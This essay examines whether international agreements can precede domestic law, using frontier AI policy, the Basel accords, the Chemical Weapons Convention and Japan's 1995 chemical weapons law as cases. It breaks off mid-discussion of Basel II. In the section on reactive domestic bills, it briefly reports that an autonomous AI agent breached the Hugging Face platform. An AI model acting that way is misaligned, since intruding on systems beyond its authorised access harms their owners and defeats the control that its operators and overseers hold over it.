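# International agreements that came before domestic regulation, and whether frontier AI could follow the same order

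## The claim that national AI law must come first

Writers on AI policy often say that a country must regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) at home before it can bind itself internationally. This order is called domestic-first. In the international-first order, states agree on a treaty or an international standard before a given country has a matching rule of its own. For AI, the dispute is about whether the United States or China could accept a binding limit on frontier AI before it has a national law on the subject.

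Detailed proposals for such a limit exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power a developer may use to train a model. The cap is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until developers can build it safely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty that would place development under oversight above a threshold of computing power.

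China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for four years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), but it is an open question whether those rules amount to a law that matches a cap on training. The US Congress has passed no frontier safety law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the leading bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision on 1 December 2026. Yet MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, claims that the US government already runs a "de-facto licensing regime" for American models. If he is right, executive practice already serves some of the functions of a statute, which makes it harder to say whether the United States is still at the stage "before it has a national law".

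### The legal terms

A treaty is an agreement between states that binds them under international law. One example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. American law uses the word only for agreements that need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and calls other international agreements by other names. The essay *Treaties Don't Exist* explains this distinction.

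Soft law consists of international standards and declarations that have no legal force. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, quotes an example from the Seoul AI summit, where governments wrote that they "plan to collaborate" on identifying thresholds of severe risk. A government that then did nothing might have been embarrassed, but it would not have broken any law.

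The Biden administration signed the Framework Convention, as McBride and Thierer (2025) recount in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*. But the treaty does not bind the United States until the country ratifies it, or formally agrees to be bound.

An implementing law is a statute or regulation that puts an international rule into force within a country. The Framework Convention requires its parties to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures". This wording allows domestic regulation to come before or after the agreement, since a country that already regulates can maintain its existing measures, while one that does not must adopt some, though not necessarily a statute.

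The models that count as frontier AI change over time. Belfield applies the term to models that use more computing power in training than any before them and that may threaten national security. In 2024 governments were settling on 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training computation as the threshold for extra scrutiny. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that led the field in 2023, used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a fifth of that. Governments intended to raise the threshold over time so that it would cover only a few systems.

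### The four premises

The domestic-first argument rests on four premises:

1. A state cannot promise what it has no regulator to deliver.
2. A state with no rule of its own has no text to propose.
3. Other states will not believe a promise that has no domestic law behind it.
4. A legislature that will not pass a law will not approve a treaty that requires one.

Writers tend to make only parts of the argument that national AI law must come first. Those who come close to making all of it mostly say that this order is easier or wiser, which is a weaker claim than saying it is the only possible one.

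Belfield's design shows why a regulator might have to come first. Until recently, he notes, governments learnt of a new cutting-edge model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. A government in that position could sign a cap on training runs, but it could not know whether a company on its own soil had broken it. His scheme therefore starts with national regulation, under which companies would notify the government before a large training run, report on their security, let auditors see how data centres use their chips, and share the results of safety tests. An international agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. Finally, a chip agreement would bar exports of the most advanced chips to any state whose domestic regime the agency had not certified.

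Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) likewise propose an international body that certifies jurisdictions, and such a body needs national regimes to inspect. But neither proposal includes the claim that domestic law is strictly necessary. Belfield describes his path as incremental, with countries still building their national regimes while the international layer grows. His chip agreement would also give a country with no AI regulation a strong reason to write some, and in that country the international rule would have come before domestic law.

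*The Early Death of International AI Governance*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, supports the premise about having a text to propose. Leicht explains that people once hoped the United States would back international governance to spread American standards, which would help American firms abroad. He thinks this unlikely, partly because the United States has no regulatory standard to export. He adds that if political momentum for regulating AI did build in the United States, Americans could act on most issues through state or federal institutions and would not need a treaty.

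Both remarks concern motive. Leicht explains why Washington would not bother to negotiate, which does not show that it could not. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) made a positive version of the same argument to the British government in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. They argued that because the international field was still fairly empty, a well-designed national bill could become the model that others follow. The United States also has more frontier AI legislation than it did. California, New York and other states have produced laws and bills, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes their core elements as inspiration for a possible federal bill.

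When Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a remark that supports the premise about credibility. He said that nothing Xi told Biden would bind the next two presidents, "which is why you need laws" (The Washington Times, 2023). Markey wanted those laws whether or not the two governments reached an agreement on AI weapons, so he was not setting a condition for diplomacy. But a foreign government could still conclude from the same fact that a promise is less credible if the next president can drop it without legal consequence. A statute would at least force that president to go back to Congress.

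McBride and Thierer object to binding AI treaties whether or not a national law comes first. They argue that states cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that checking an AI agreement would take deep access to models, data and code that no competitor is likely to grant. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, expressed some of the same distrust when he told Semafor in May 2026 that he was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner".

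The premise about legislatures is a reconstruction, but the US Senate's vote thresholds make it easy to see why someone would hold it. Most bills need 60 votes there, because a minority can otherwise block them by filibuster. A treaty in the American sense needs 67 if every senator votes. The Democrats, who favour more AI regulation, will hold 56 seats in the new Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. If they all voted together, they would need four Republican votes for an AI bill and eleven for an AI treaty. If the treaty also called for an implementing law, the House and the Senate would have to pass that law in the ordinary way.

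Even the easier of these two votes has been hard to win. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The November elections changed the majorities but not the presidency. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and his administration has opposed binding AI safety mandates, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. He would also have to negotiate any treaty and send it to the Senate. The premise applies much less to China, where the legislature follows the Communist Party's leadership and is hardly a separate hurdle.

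Some legislators who reject a domestic rule may object only to their country following it alone, but this last premise assumes that they object to the rule itself. The Carnegie Endowment notes that opponents of American AI regulation constantly invoke competition with China, and Trump cited the American lead when he cancelled the signing of an AI order in 2026 (he issued a slimmer one two weeks later). Unlike a purely American statute, a rule that also bound China would meet that objection. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that he supported talks with Beijing so that there would be "some kind of international agreement".

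The strongest published version of the claim is probably in Ball's (2025) *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which argues that the United States does best to put its effort into domestic work. Ball expects opportunities for international cooperation to arise, and thinks governments are most likely to take them if working American practices already exist. This makes domestic practice a large advantage but not a precondition. Ball also does not have a federal statute in mind. He wants competing private bodies to do the governing, because he expects interest groups to capture a central AI regulator and Congress to underfund it.

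Others reject a fixed sequence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes starting with evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments, but he says the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order". "Chips for Peace", a proposal published in Lawfare, goes further by making domestic regulation of frontier AI a commitment under the international agreement. Member states would also commit to sharing the benefits of safe systems and to keeping non-members from undercutting them, with access to advanced chips used as leverage. A state could join before it had a frontier AI law, because joining would commit it to passing one.

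### Agreements before and after powerful AI

Leicht's main argument distinguishes *a priori* agreements, which states make before anyone develops and deploys very powerful AI, from *a posteriori* agreements, which respond to something AI has already done. He thinks *a priori* agreements are nearly impossible because no large AI power has much incentive to offer terms that the others could accept. Governments also disagree about how important AI will be, and each is liable to change its mind during long talks. His example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical measure on a marginal subject. When AI became politically prominent, heads of government reopened bargains that lower officials had struck, and the act almost failed.

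Leicht argues that reactive agreements have better precedents. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ended an arms race that argument alone had not stopped, once Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need of more ships. The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme dealt with one danger from one country, decades after everyone understood what nuclear weapons do, and it included China and Russia, though Leicht concedes that it did not last. For AI, he imagines triggers such as a cyberattack, an engineered pathogen, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, or an arms race that starts to hurt the leading countries. Leaders would then negotiate within hours, with improvised teams of advisers, so he wants researchers to have short, modular proposals ready before a crisis.

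This distinction is independent of the one between domestic-first and international-first. For Leicht, the timing of an agreement depends on the state of the technology, while in the domestic-first argument it depends on the state of national law. A reactive agreement could easily be international-first, because a crisis summit would leave legislatures little time to act beforehand. It could also come after national laws, if governments had written them before the crisis.

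Domestic bills can be reactive too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Two days later, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). By then the White House had taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline needs no statute, but it also doesn't limit anyone's training runs.

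### Three cases on the other side

People who doubt the domestic-first argument point to three older regimes, and designers of AI institutions already borrow from two of them. Belfield cites the chemical weapons inspectorate as a model for the agency he proposes. He also lists the Financial Action Task Force among the analogies for the body Trager and colleagues propose.

The Basel accords are non-binding standards on bank capital. National regulators wrote them into their own rules under delegated authority, which is power a legislature has already given to officials. The accords therefore seem to contradict the premise that an international rule must wait for a legislature willing to pass a new law.

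The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass national legislation and set up a national authority to carry out the treaty. This seems to contradict the premise that a state cannot make a commitment until it has a regulator to carry it out.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering, issues recommendations that are soft law. Many countries adopted them without having helped to write them, under peer review and the threat of being placed on a public list. This seems to contradict two premises of the claim that national law must come first, because those countries needed no text of their own and other states could rely on the reviewers' findings instead of trusting a promise.

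## What it means for an agreement to come first and to cause a law

The Basel accords, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the FATF recommendations count against the domestic-first argument only if the international rule came before the national laws and helped cause them. Both conditions are hard to establish, because the same agreement can come before national law in some countries and after it in others, and a country may pass a law after an agreement for unrelated reasons.

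### Three readings of "first"

On the strictest reading, an agreement came first only if no country had a matching rule when states agreed on it. On a looser reading, it came first if the leading states, those that shaped its content, had no such rule. On the loosest reading, it came first if one particular follower state, a state that adopts an international rule it had little part in writing, had no such rule.

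Suppose one country passes a statute and persuades a hundred others to sign a treaty with the same content, and those hundred then legislate. The treaty came before domestic law in the hundred countries but after it in the country that proposed it, so people on both sides of the argument could cite it truthfully. The United States has been the proposer more than once. Its foreign bribery statute of 1977, banking statute of 1983 and early money-laundering laws all preceded international rules on the same subjects.

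The premise about having a text to propose concerns leading states. Examples of follower states don't refute it, however many there are, because someone else supplied their text. The premise about needing a regulator applies to every state, so even one follower that made a promise before building its regulator counts against it. Leading states matter most for frontier AI, because the United States and China would have to write any serious limit themselves.

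The answer also depends on what counts as a matching rule. A 1995 article on the website of IPPNW (2023), an international federation of physicians against nuclear war, reports that Japan had no law against producing chemical weapons. Killing people with poison gas had been murder there long before 1995, but the law of murder was not a match because the Convention requires states to prevent production. A matching rule does not have to be an identical statute. According to the same article, states may prevent production however they like, from better customs enforcement to licences for buying certain chemicals.

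Which came first also depends on which date is used for the agreement. States settle a treaty's text, then sign it and ratify it, and it enters into force later still. In July 1995 the British government told Parliament that it needed a new statute before it could ratify the Convention (Hansard 1995, the official parliamentary record). A country with that practice fits both definitions, because its law comes after states agree on the treaty but before the country binds itself. The date that matters is when states settled the text, because from then on legislators had an international rule to match. By that test the Convention was international-first for Britain. Defenders of the domestic-first argument can still fairly reply that Britain would not bind itself until the law was in place.

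### What "caused" means

An agreement caused a law if, without it, the law would not have passed, or would have passed later or with different content. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. For example, a treaty can determine a law's content even if a crisis determined when the law passed.

An agreement can also make a state's existing law harder to repeal. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins argue that even a committed government may later be tempted to go back on its policy, and that doing so would do more damage to its reputation if it had signed a treaty.

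Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, so evidence that it caused a law is always indirect. Timing is the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest. A law passed after an agreement may have other causes, and legislators may pass a law before an agreement because they expect diplomats to finish it soon.

Copied text is better evidence of a treaty's influence on a law, but mainly on the law's content. A legislature that had already decided to act might borrow a treaty's definitions because they were readily available. The treaty and the new law might also both copy an older statute from a leading state.

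Legislators' statements can show why they passed a law, but politicians have a reason to cite an international obligation whatever their motives, because it makes a bill harder to oppose. The most informative comparison is usually with countries under less pressure from the agreement. If those countries passed the same law at the same time, the agreement probably made little difference.

### States that would have acted anyway

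States tend to join agreements whose terms they can accept, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they sign easy ones. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier music.

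They propose asking how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. This applies the counterfactual test to a whole agreement. The deeper a treaty is, the more tempting it is to cheat. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts those tariffs by 5 per cent can survive if a cheat faces two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Good compliance with shallow treaties is therefore poor evidence that states would obey a deep one, such as a cap on training runs that American and Chinese companies badly want to carry out.

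Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked for this selection effect in Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Members that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. The sick take it and the healthy do not, so comparing their health afterwards reveals little about the drug's effect.

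Her data cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. The share of countries with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent about four years before they signed. In her statistical model, countries that would sign within four years behaved no differently from those that had already signed. This is partly because the Fund generally urged members to sign only after they had removed their restrictions. She concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain countries.

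Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A commitment that is damaging to break should attract governments that expect to keep it, and may then keep them compliant when circumstances change. They also argued that a treaty can cause good behaviour before signing, since a government that means to sign has reason to find out whether it can comply.

Part of the dispute was statistical. Simmons had earlier estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, and von Stein's method reduced this to about 13. When Simmons and Hopkins reran von Stein's model without its correction for selection, the estimates rose by only about four points. Most of the gap came from other modelling choices, especially how each study handled the time since a country's last restriction.

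They then paired countries that signed with similar countries that did not, matching them on past restrictions and on signs of political will such as openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions (95 per cent confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1). This is decent evidence that signing had some effect, but weak evidence of how large it was. About a third of the 66 signings had no good match, and matching cannot remove unmeasured differences between countries.

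Article VIII is also an unusual case because the Fund wanted members to comply before they accepted its obligations, which is close to a domestic-first design. Early compliance would mean something different under a treaty that requires new legislation, where a law passed shortly before ratification could be the treaty's main effect.

### Common shocks

A single event can produce both an agreement and national laws. If diplomats finish before legislators do, the agreement will appear to have caused the laws even if it had no influence on them.

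This mistake is especially easy to make with Leicht's reactive agreements, because by definition they follow a crisis. Suppose the United States and China had set up their incident hotline after the Hugging Face breach, and Congress had then passed the AI Kill Switch Act. The agreement would have come before the law, but the breach could have caused both.

To separate the two causes, one can look for countries that felt the shock but stayed out of the agreement, and for countries that joined but were barely affected by the shock. One can also check the law for provisions that make sense only as a response to one of the two causes.

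### Japan's chemical weapons law of 1995

On 20 March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Japan enacted its Chemical Weapons Prohibition Law sixteen days later, on 5 April. A reader who knew only these two dates would probably conclude that the attack caused the law.

But the Convention had been open for signature since 1993, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Chemical Weapons*, by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, describes the law as Japan's means of implementing the Convention, which Japan ratified on 15 September 1995 and which entered into force on 29 April 1997. Japan's case is therefore international-first, although the law preceded both ratification and entry into force. The attack is a competing explanation for the law, but it came too late to have produced the Convention, so it was not a common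 shock in the strict sense.

The text of the law is strong evidence that the Convention led to it. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and Control of Specific Chemicals* (1995) has a chapter on inspections by an international organisation. In the Japanese text, the first article lists implementing the Convention as a purpose of the law, and the second defines toxic chemicals in line with the Convention. A government concerned only about terrorists would have had little reason to let international inspectors into its chemical plants.

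Japan's parliament also passed a separate ban on sarin and similar substances that April. Without a treaty, the attack might have led to a law like this one, a criminal prohibition with no international inspections. The ban is imperfect evidence of this, because parliament had already passed the law implementing the treaty and had no need to repeat its contents.

The dates on which the main law took effect reflect both causes. The economy ministry explains that controls on chemicals such as sarin began on 5 May 1995, without waiting for the Convention to enter into force, to prevent a similar attack. Other provisions began only on 19 March 1997, according to a cabinet order on Japanese Law Translation, about six weeks before the Convention entered into force.

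Japan's practice with other treaties suggests that it would have passed the law even without the attack. It enacted a law to implement the Biological Weapons Convention before ratifying that treaty in 1982, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and in 2001 it amended seven laws to ratify and implement a convention on terrorist bombings.

Britain, which had no such attack, was moving toward the same kind of law more slowly. On 3 April 1995, two days before Japan enacted its law, the minister Michael Heseltine told the Commons that the British bill would come "as soon as parliamentary time permits", according to Hansard. In July the government was still planning to publish a draft. This suggests that the attack may have sped up Japan's law by some months.

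The Philippines has taken much longer. According to Senator Jinggoy Estrada, its Senate passed a chemical weapons bill 31 years after the country signed the Convention and 28 years after the Senate agreed to ratification. Signing a treaty that requires a law does not guarantee that the law will soon follow, so Japan's signature alone cannot explain why Japan acted in April 1995.

It would help a good deal to know whether the Japanese bill existed before 20 March. Officials probably had a draft already, because sixteen days is very little time to write and pass a statute of more than forty articles. If they did, the attack can have done little more than speed up the bill and bring some of its controls forward. If they started after the attack, the Convention may have served mainly as a convenient template.

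A yes-or-no test of causation works better on particular features of a law than on the law as a whole, because either cause might have been enough to produce some law. Japan would probably have banned sarin even without the Convention, and it would probably have implemented the Convention even if the attack had never happened. The Convention explains the international inspections, and the attack explains the timing of the sarin controls, which began in May 1995.

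The case also bears on the dispute about Article VIII. Japan changed its law five months before it ratified the Convention, so anyone who looked only at changes after ratification would give the Convention no credit. The wording of the law supports Simmons and Hopkins on this point, since it suggests that Japan was complying early with a treaty it meant to join.

### Two countries that differ only in membership

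Imagine two countries with the same legislature, chemical industry, trading partners and public opinion. A coin toss decides which one joins the Convention. If one had chosen to join instead, whatever led it to do so would be a second difference between them.

Suppose the same cult attacks both capitals. If the member country passes a law that requires industry declarations and international inspections, while the other country only bans sarin, then membership caused the declarations and inspections, and the attack was enough to cause the ban. If both countries pass the same law in the same month, membership did not cause it.

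When a member and a non-member pass the same law, the agreement might have caused both laws. The non-member might have copied the member's law because its exporters feared losing customers in member states. Economists would call this a spillover, and it means that comparing members with non-members can understate an agreement's effect. The risk is greatest where a state or its firms would lose a lot of trade, finance or market access by not adopting the rule. Measuring the agreement's full effect would require knowing what countries would have done if nobody had written it.

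Von Stein observes that real twins of this kind hardly exist. The matched pairs that Simmons and Hopkins built are a practical substitute, and a historian who compares Japan with Britain does the same thing with a sample of two.

### Four routes by which rules spread

Political scientists often distinguish four ways a rule spreads from one country to another: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. An agreement can spread a rule in any of these ways, and each tends to leave different evidence.

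Under coercion, a powerful state or organisation threatens a country with a penalty. A threat with a deadline, followed by a law passed just in time, is evidence of this. Such laws often bring only compliance on paper, meaning the country has passed the required law but may not enforce it or reduce the harm. Enforcement should weaken if the threat goes away.

Competition can lead a government to adopt a rule without any threat, because its rivals have gained investment or customers by adopting it. If competition is the cause, countries should follow their commercial competitors more closely than their allies, and banks or exporters should be among those lobbying for the change. Simmons explains Article VIII in a similar way, arguing that governments signed to reassure markets that doubted their policies.

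Learning means officials adopt a rule because they have seen evidence that it works elsewhere. One would expect to find studies and consultations, and to see officials adapt the rule to local conditions or drop it when the results are bad. Emulation means a government adopts a rule because respected countries have it. One would then expect the government to copy the rule closely, including clauses the country has no use for, and to give speeches about international standing rather than results.

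The same material can lead to either learning or emulation. Japan's economy ministry publishes its chemical weapons law and its training slides for officials in developing countries. An official who used them to work out which local factories needed inspection would be learning from Japan, while one who copied the law for a country with no chemical industry would probably be emulating Japan.

Legal obligation does not fit neatly into any of the four. The Philippine House passed its chemical weapons bill by 197 votes to none in January 2024. *Bill prohibiting chemical weapons gets final House nod* (Cervantes, 2024) presents the bill as a way to meet the country's commitments under the Convention. Because the bill came so long after the Convention, strong coercion or competition seems unlikely to explain it. The Convention still gave legislators a reason to act and much of the bill's content,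 even though they did not act quickly.

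## The Basel accords: a non-binding standard that regulators wrote into national rules

The Basel accords are international standards for bank capital, the part of a bank's funding that it has no obligation to repay. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of officials from central banks and supervisory agencies, writes them. The central bank governors of the G-10, a group of rich industrial countries, created the Committee in 1974 under the auspices of the Bank for International Settlements (Walter 2004, *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*).

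The Committee issued Basel I in 1988, Basel II in 2004 and Basel III in 2010, and added a last set of standards to Basel III in 2017. Basel I best supports the doubt that national law must come first, because it spread to more than 100 countries. The later accords ran into much more trouble, some of it from the governments that had done most to write them.

### How a capital requirement works

When borrowers default, the loss falls on a bank's capital before it reaches depositors and other creditors. A bank with more capital can therefore lose more money and stay solvent.

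Basel I gave each kind of bank asset a weight meant to reflect its risk, and required capital of at least 8 per cent of the weighted total. For example, a bank might have 100 in government bonds, 100 in mortgages and 100 in loans to companies. If the weights are 0, 50 and 100 per cent respectively, the bank has 0 + 50 + 100 = 150 of risk-weighted assets and needs at least 12 of capital. If it borrows the other 288, a loss of 10 on its company loans would leave it with 290 of assets to cover 288 of debts, but a loss of 13 would make it insolvent.

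The weights also affect which assets banks choose to hold. If this bank sold its company loans and bought more government bonds, its requirement would fall from 12 to 4. But if it moved the same 100 from a solid company to a shaky one, it would earn more interest with no change in its requirement. Daniel Tarullo, a legal scholar who wrote a history of the accords, argued that Basel I gave banks a reason to move towards the riskiest loans within each category, as Lyngen (2012) reports in *Basel III*.

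A country can also announce the 8 per cent minimum and then weaken it by setting the risk weights too low or by letting banks count doubtful items as capital (Oxford Law Blogs, 2016). If 4 of the example bank's 12 in capital would not really absorb a loss, the bank still reports a ratio of 8 per cent, but its usable capital is only 8 out of 150, or 5.3 per cent. Basel I tried to limit this by sorting capital into two tiers, with common equity and preferred stock in the first and weaker instruments, such as debt that ranks behind other creditors, in the second. Even so, many regulators later let banks fill the first tier with instruments that seemed unlikely to help in a crisis.

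### From the debt crisis to the accord of 1988

According to Lyngen, the political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors trace Basel I to American domestic politics. American banks had lent large sums to developing countries that then struggled to repay. The US government considered funding International Monetary Fund credits that those countries would have used to service their debts. Taxpayers would in effect have been rescuing the banks, and voters and Congress firmly opposed it.

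The obvious alternative was to make the banks hold more capital, and Congress addressed this in the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983. But a bank that must hold more capital can lend less, so a strict rule that applied only in the United States would have helped foreign banks when Japanese and German banks were already gaining on American ones. If every major country imposed the same rule, American banks would lose little ground.

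In late 1986, American and British regulators postponed work on their separate standards and developed a common one. Once they agreed, they began to hint that they might impose it on foreign banks that wanted to buy a bank in either country, or perhaps even to do business there. Japan and Germany had resisted an international standard because it would be expensive for their banks. But being shut out of New York and London would have cost those banks far more, and both governments dropped their opposition.

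According to Rodríguez (2002) in *International Banking Regulation*, the G-10 governors approved the accord in July 1988 for internationally active banks only. Most of the Committee's members adopted it on schedule.

### The countries for which Basel came first

Basel I was not international-first in the strictest sense, which requires that no country had a matching rule beforehand. The United States already had its 1983 statute, and American and British regulators were working on their own capital standards before they tried to persuade anyone else.

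The same facts count against the looser reading, which looks only at the leading states, because regulators in both countries were already working on the problem before the two governments struck their deal. Neither country had a finished risk-weighted rule at that point, since they had broken off their national work and settled the details together. A defender of the international-first view could fairly say that the content of the rule was settled internationally first.

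The order was different for follower states. Japan and Germany regulated their banks long before 1988, but the common minimum ratio came from outside and against their wishes. Walter notes that most developing countries formally adopted the accord in the 1990s. They had no part in writing it. Some may already have had an older capital rule, but for nearly all of them the 8 per cent risk-weighted standard was set internationally before it entered domestic rules.

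Basel II is a better example of a leading state that sought an international agreement before changing its own rules. From 1998 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued that Basel I no longer captured what the largest banks were doing. American regulators drove the negotiations that followed, and the Committee settled the text in June 2004, as Quaglia (2019) recounts in *The Politics of State Compliance with International 'Soft Law' in Finance*. The United States did not adopt a matching rule until December 2007. But Basel II only revised a kind of regulation that the country already had, so it is weak evidence about subjects that a government has never regulated.

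Basel III is a mixed case, because the United States made the political decision to have stricter capital rules before the accord was finished but wrote the detailed rules afterward. While the Committee was still negotiating, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American statute to follow the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and used it to tell regulators to strengthen capital requirements.

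### How a text without legal force became law

American regulators can put a Basel agreement into effect without sending it to the Senate, because non-binding international agreements need no ratification. Congress has already given the banking agencies the power to write capital rules. The agencies publish a draft rule, invite comments, revise the draft and issue a final rule, which binds banks like any other regulation.

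The European Union, which makes up a large part of the rich world, works differently because its legislators have to vote the Basel standards into law. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers, which represents the member governments, must both agree to it. In 2006 the EU put Basel II into its capital requirements directives, which member states had to carry out through national law, and in 2013 it adopted a legislative package for Basel III.

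The American case shows that an international rule need not wait for a legislature to pass a law. In November 2003, the House committee on financial services sent the regulators a 13-page letter insisting that Congress review Basel II before any final agreement, but the regulators were free to conclude the agreement without that review. Basel depended, however, on agencies that already had staff, legal powers and banks that were used to obeying them, so it does not support the idea that a state can make promises before it has a regulator.

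Politicians also limit how independently regulators can negotiate. Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor whose work Lyngen summarises, argues that politicians choose the heads of the agencies, write the statutes that give the agencies their powers, and can threaten to legislate if they dislike a rule. Interest groups that lose the argument in Basel can therefore still press it at home. Verdier is disputing the view of Anne-Marie Slaughter and other admirers of regulator networks that appointed specialists can solve technical problems relatively free from politics. Legislators tend to notice negotiations late. Congress, for example, held its first hearing on Basel II in February 2003, more than three years after the negotiations began.

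### Why more than 100 countries adopted Basel I

The G-10 countries negotiated Basel I with Luxembourg and Switzerland, and by the late 1990s over 100 countries had implemented it. Quillin calls this extraordinary because the accord had no enforcement mechanism and nobody made a systematic effort to spread it. Scholars disagree about why so many countries implemented it.

Some explanations treat the accord as cooperation for mutual benefit. Slaughter's account of regulatory networks is one example. It draws on theories of international cooperation by Robert Keohane and Ethan Kapstein. On this view, banking had become global, a failure in one country could hurt others, and regulators with similar training found a rule that made everyone safer.

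Oatley and Nabors reject that. They think the United States used the accord to shift costs onto foreign banks, so that it could satisfy its voters without hurting its own banking industry. The resistance of Japan and Germany is good evidence for this view, since governments do not usually have to be threatened into something that benefits them. But the view explains how the original members came to agree much better than it explains what happened afterwards, because neither Washington nor London had much reason to worry about competition from banks in most of the countries that adopted Basel I in the 1990s.

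Beth Simmons and other scholars who stress unequal power argue that large financial centres shape a standard to suit themselves, so they can comply easily while smaller countries have to adjust. Quaglia objects that, on this view, the United States and the EU should comply well, but each has failed to comply with an accord it helped to shape.

The best-known statistical test is by Ho (2002), in *Compliance with International Soft Law*. He examined which economic and political characteristics of 107 countries went together with implementing Basel I. Market forces explained part of the pattern, which fits the idea that countries adopt the standard to protect their reputation with investors. The most consistent finding was that democracies were more likely to implement it. There was some evidence that implementation was less likely under corruption and under divided government, in which rival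 parties control different branches of the state.

Ho also found that countries that had been through a banking crisis were less likely to adopt the accord. If they had learned from the crisis, they should have been more likely to adopt a rule meant to prevent another. This is some evidence against the idea that a disaster makes governments receptive to international rules, although a country whose banks are still weak may just be unable to afford a higher capital requirement. After Japan's economy turned down, for example, the accord's requirements became prohibitively expensive for Japanese banks, and the authorities under-enforced them.

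A later study with the same main title as Ho's, *Compliance with International Soft Law*, re-examined the question using a neural network, a statistical method that can pick up more complicated patterns. Like Ho's study, it found a positive effect of democracy, and it found that savings rates and government effectiveness also mattered. The new method better predicted which countries would implement the accord. But good prediction does not show why they did so, because democracies differ from other countries in many ways that might affect banking policy.

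Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, disputes the market explanation with evidence from South Korea and Taiwan, neither of which took part in writing the accord. A simpler motive requires no pressure from investors. Quillin observes that regulators around the world want to be seen enforcing the standard, and that banks want to comply with it, even though bankers and economists have criticised it from the start.

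The most plausible explanation is that countries adopted the rule for different reasons. The threat of exclusion from American and British markets led Japan and Germany to agree. After that, reputation with investors or other regulators probably did more to spread the rule. A regulator could adopt the 8 per cent ratio and then define capital generously, so the reputation was fairly easy to acquire, which may largely explain why so many countries wanted it.

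### Basel II and the American community banks

Quaglia explains the trouble with the later accords as a two-stage process. In the first stage, elected officials leave the negotiations to regulators, and the largest international banks do most of the lobbying because they have the money, expertise and access. In the second, the regulators take the text back to their own countries, where it becomes clear who stands to lose. The losers are often smaller domestic banks with good connections to their own legislators. These banks then work with politicians to delay or change the rule.

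Basel II allowed large banks to estimate the riskiness of their loans with their own models, as they had asked. In late 2003, American regulators decided to apply it only to about a dozen banks, which held roughly two-thirds of the industry's assets. Some 7,000 others would stay on Basel I.

An official impact study in 2005 found that the change would cut required capital by about 15 per cent on average, and by more than 26 per cent at half of the large banks it covered. Community banks, which are small local lenders, saw this as a subsidy to their competitors. Suppose a community bank and a large bank each hold $100 of mortgages. At a risk weight of 50 per cent, the community bank needs $4 of capital. If the large bank's model puts the weight at 20 per cent, the large bank needs only $1.60, so it can offer borrowers a lower interest rate and still make the same return on its capital.

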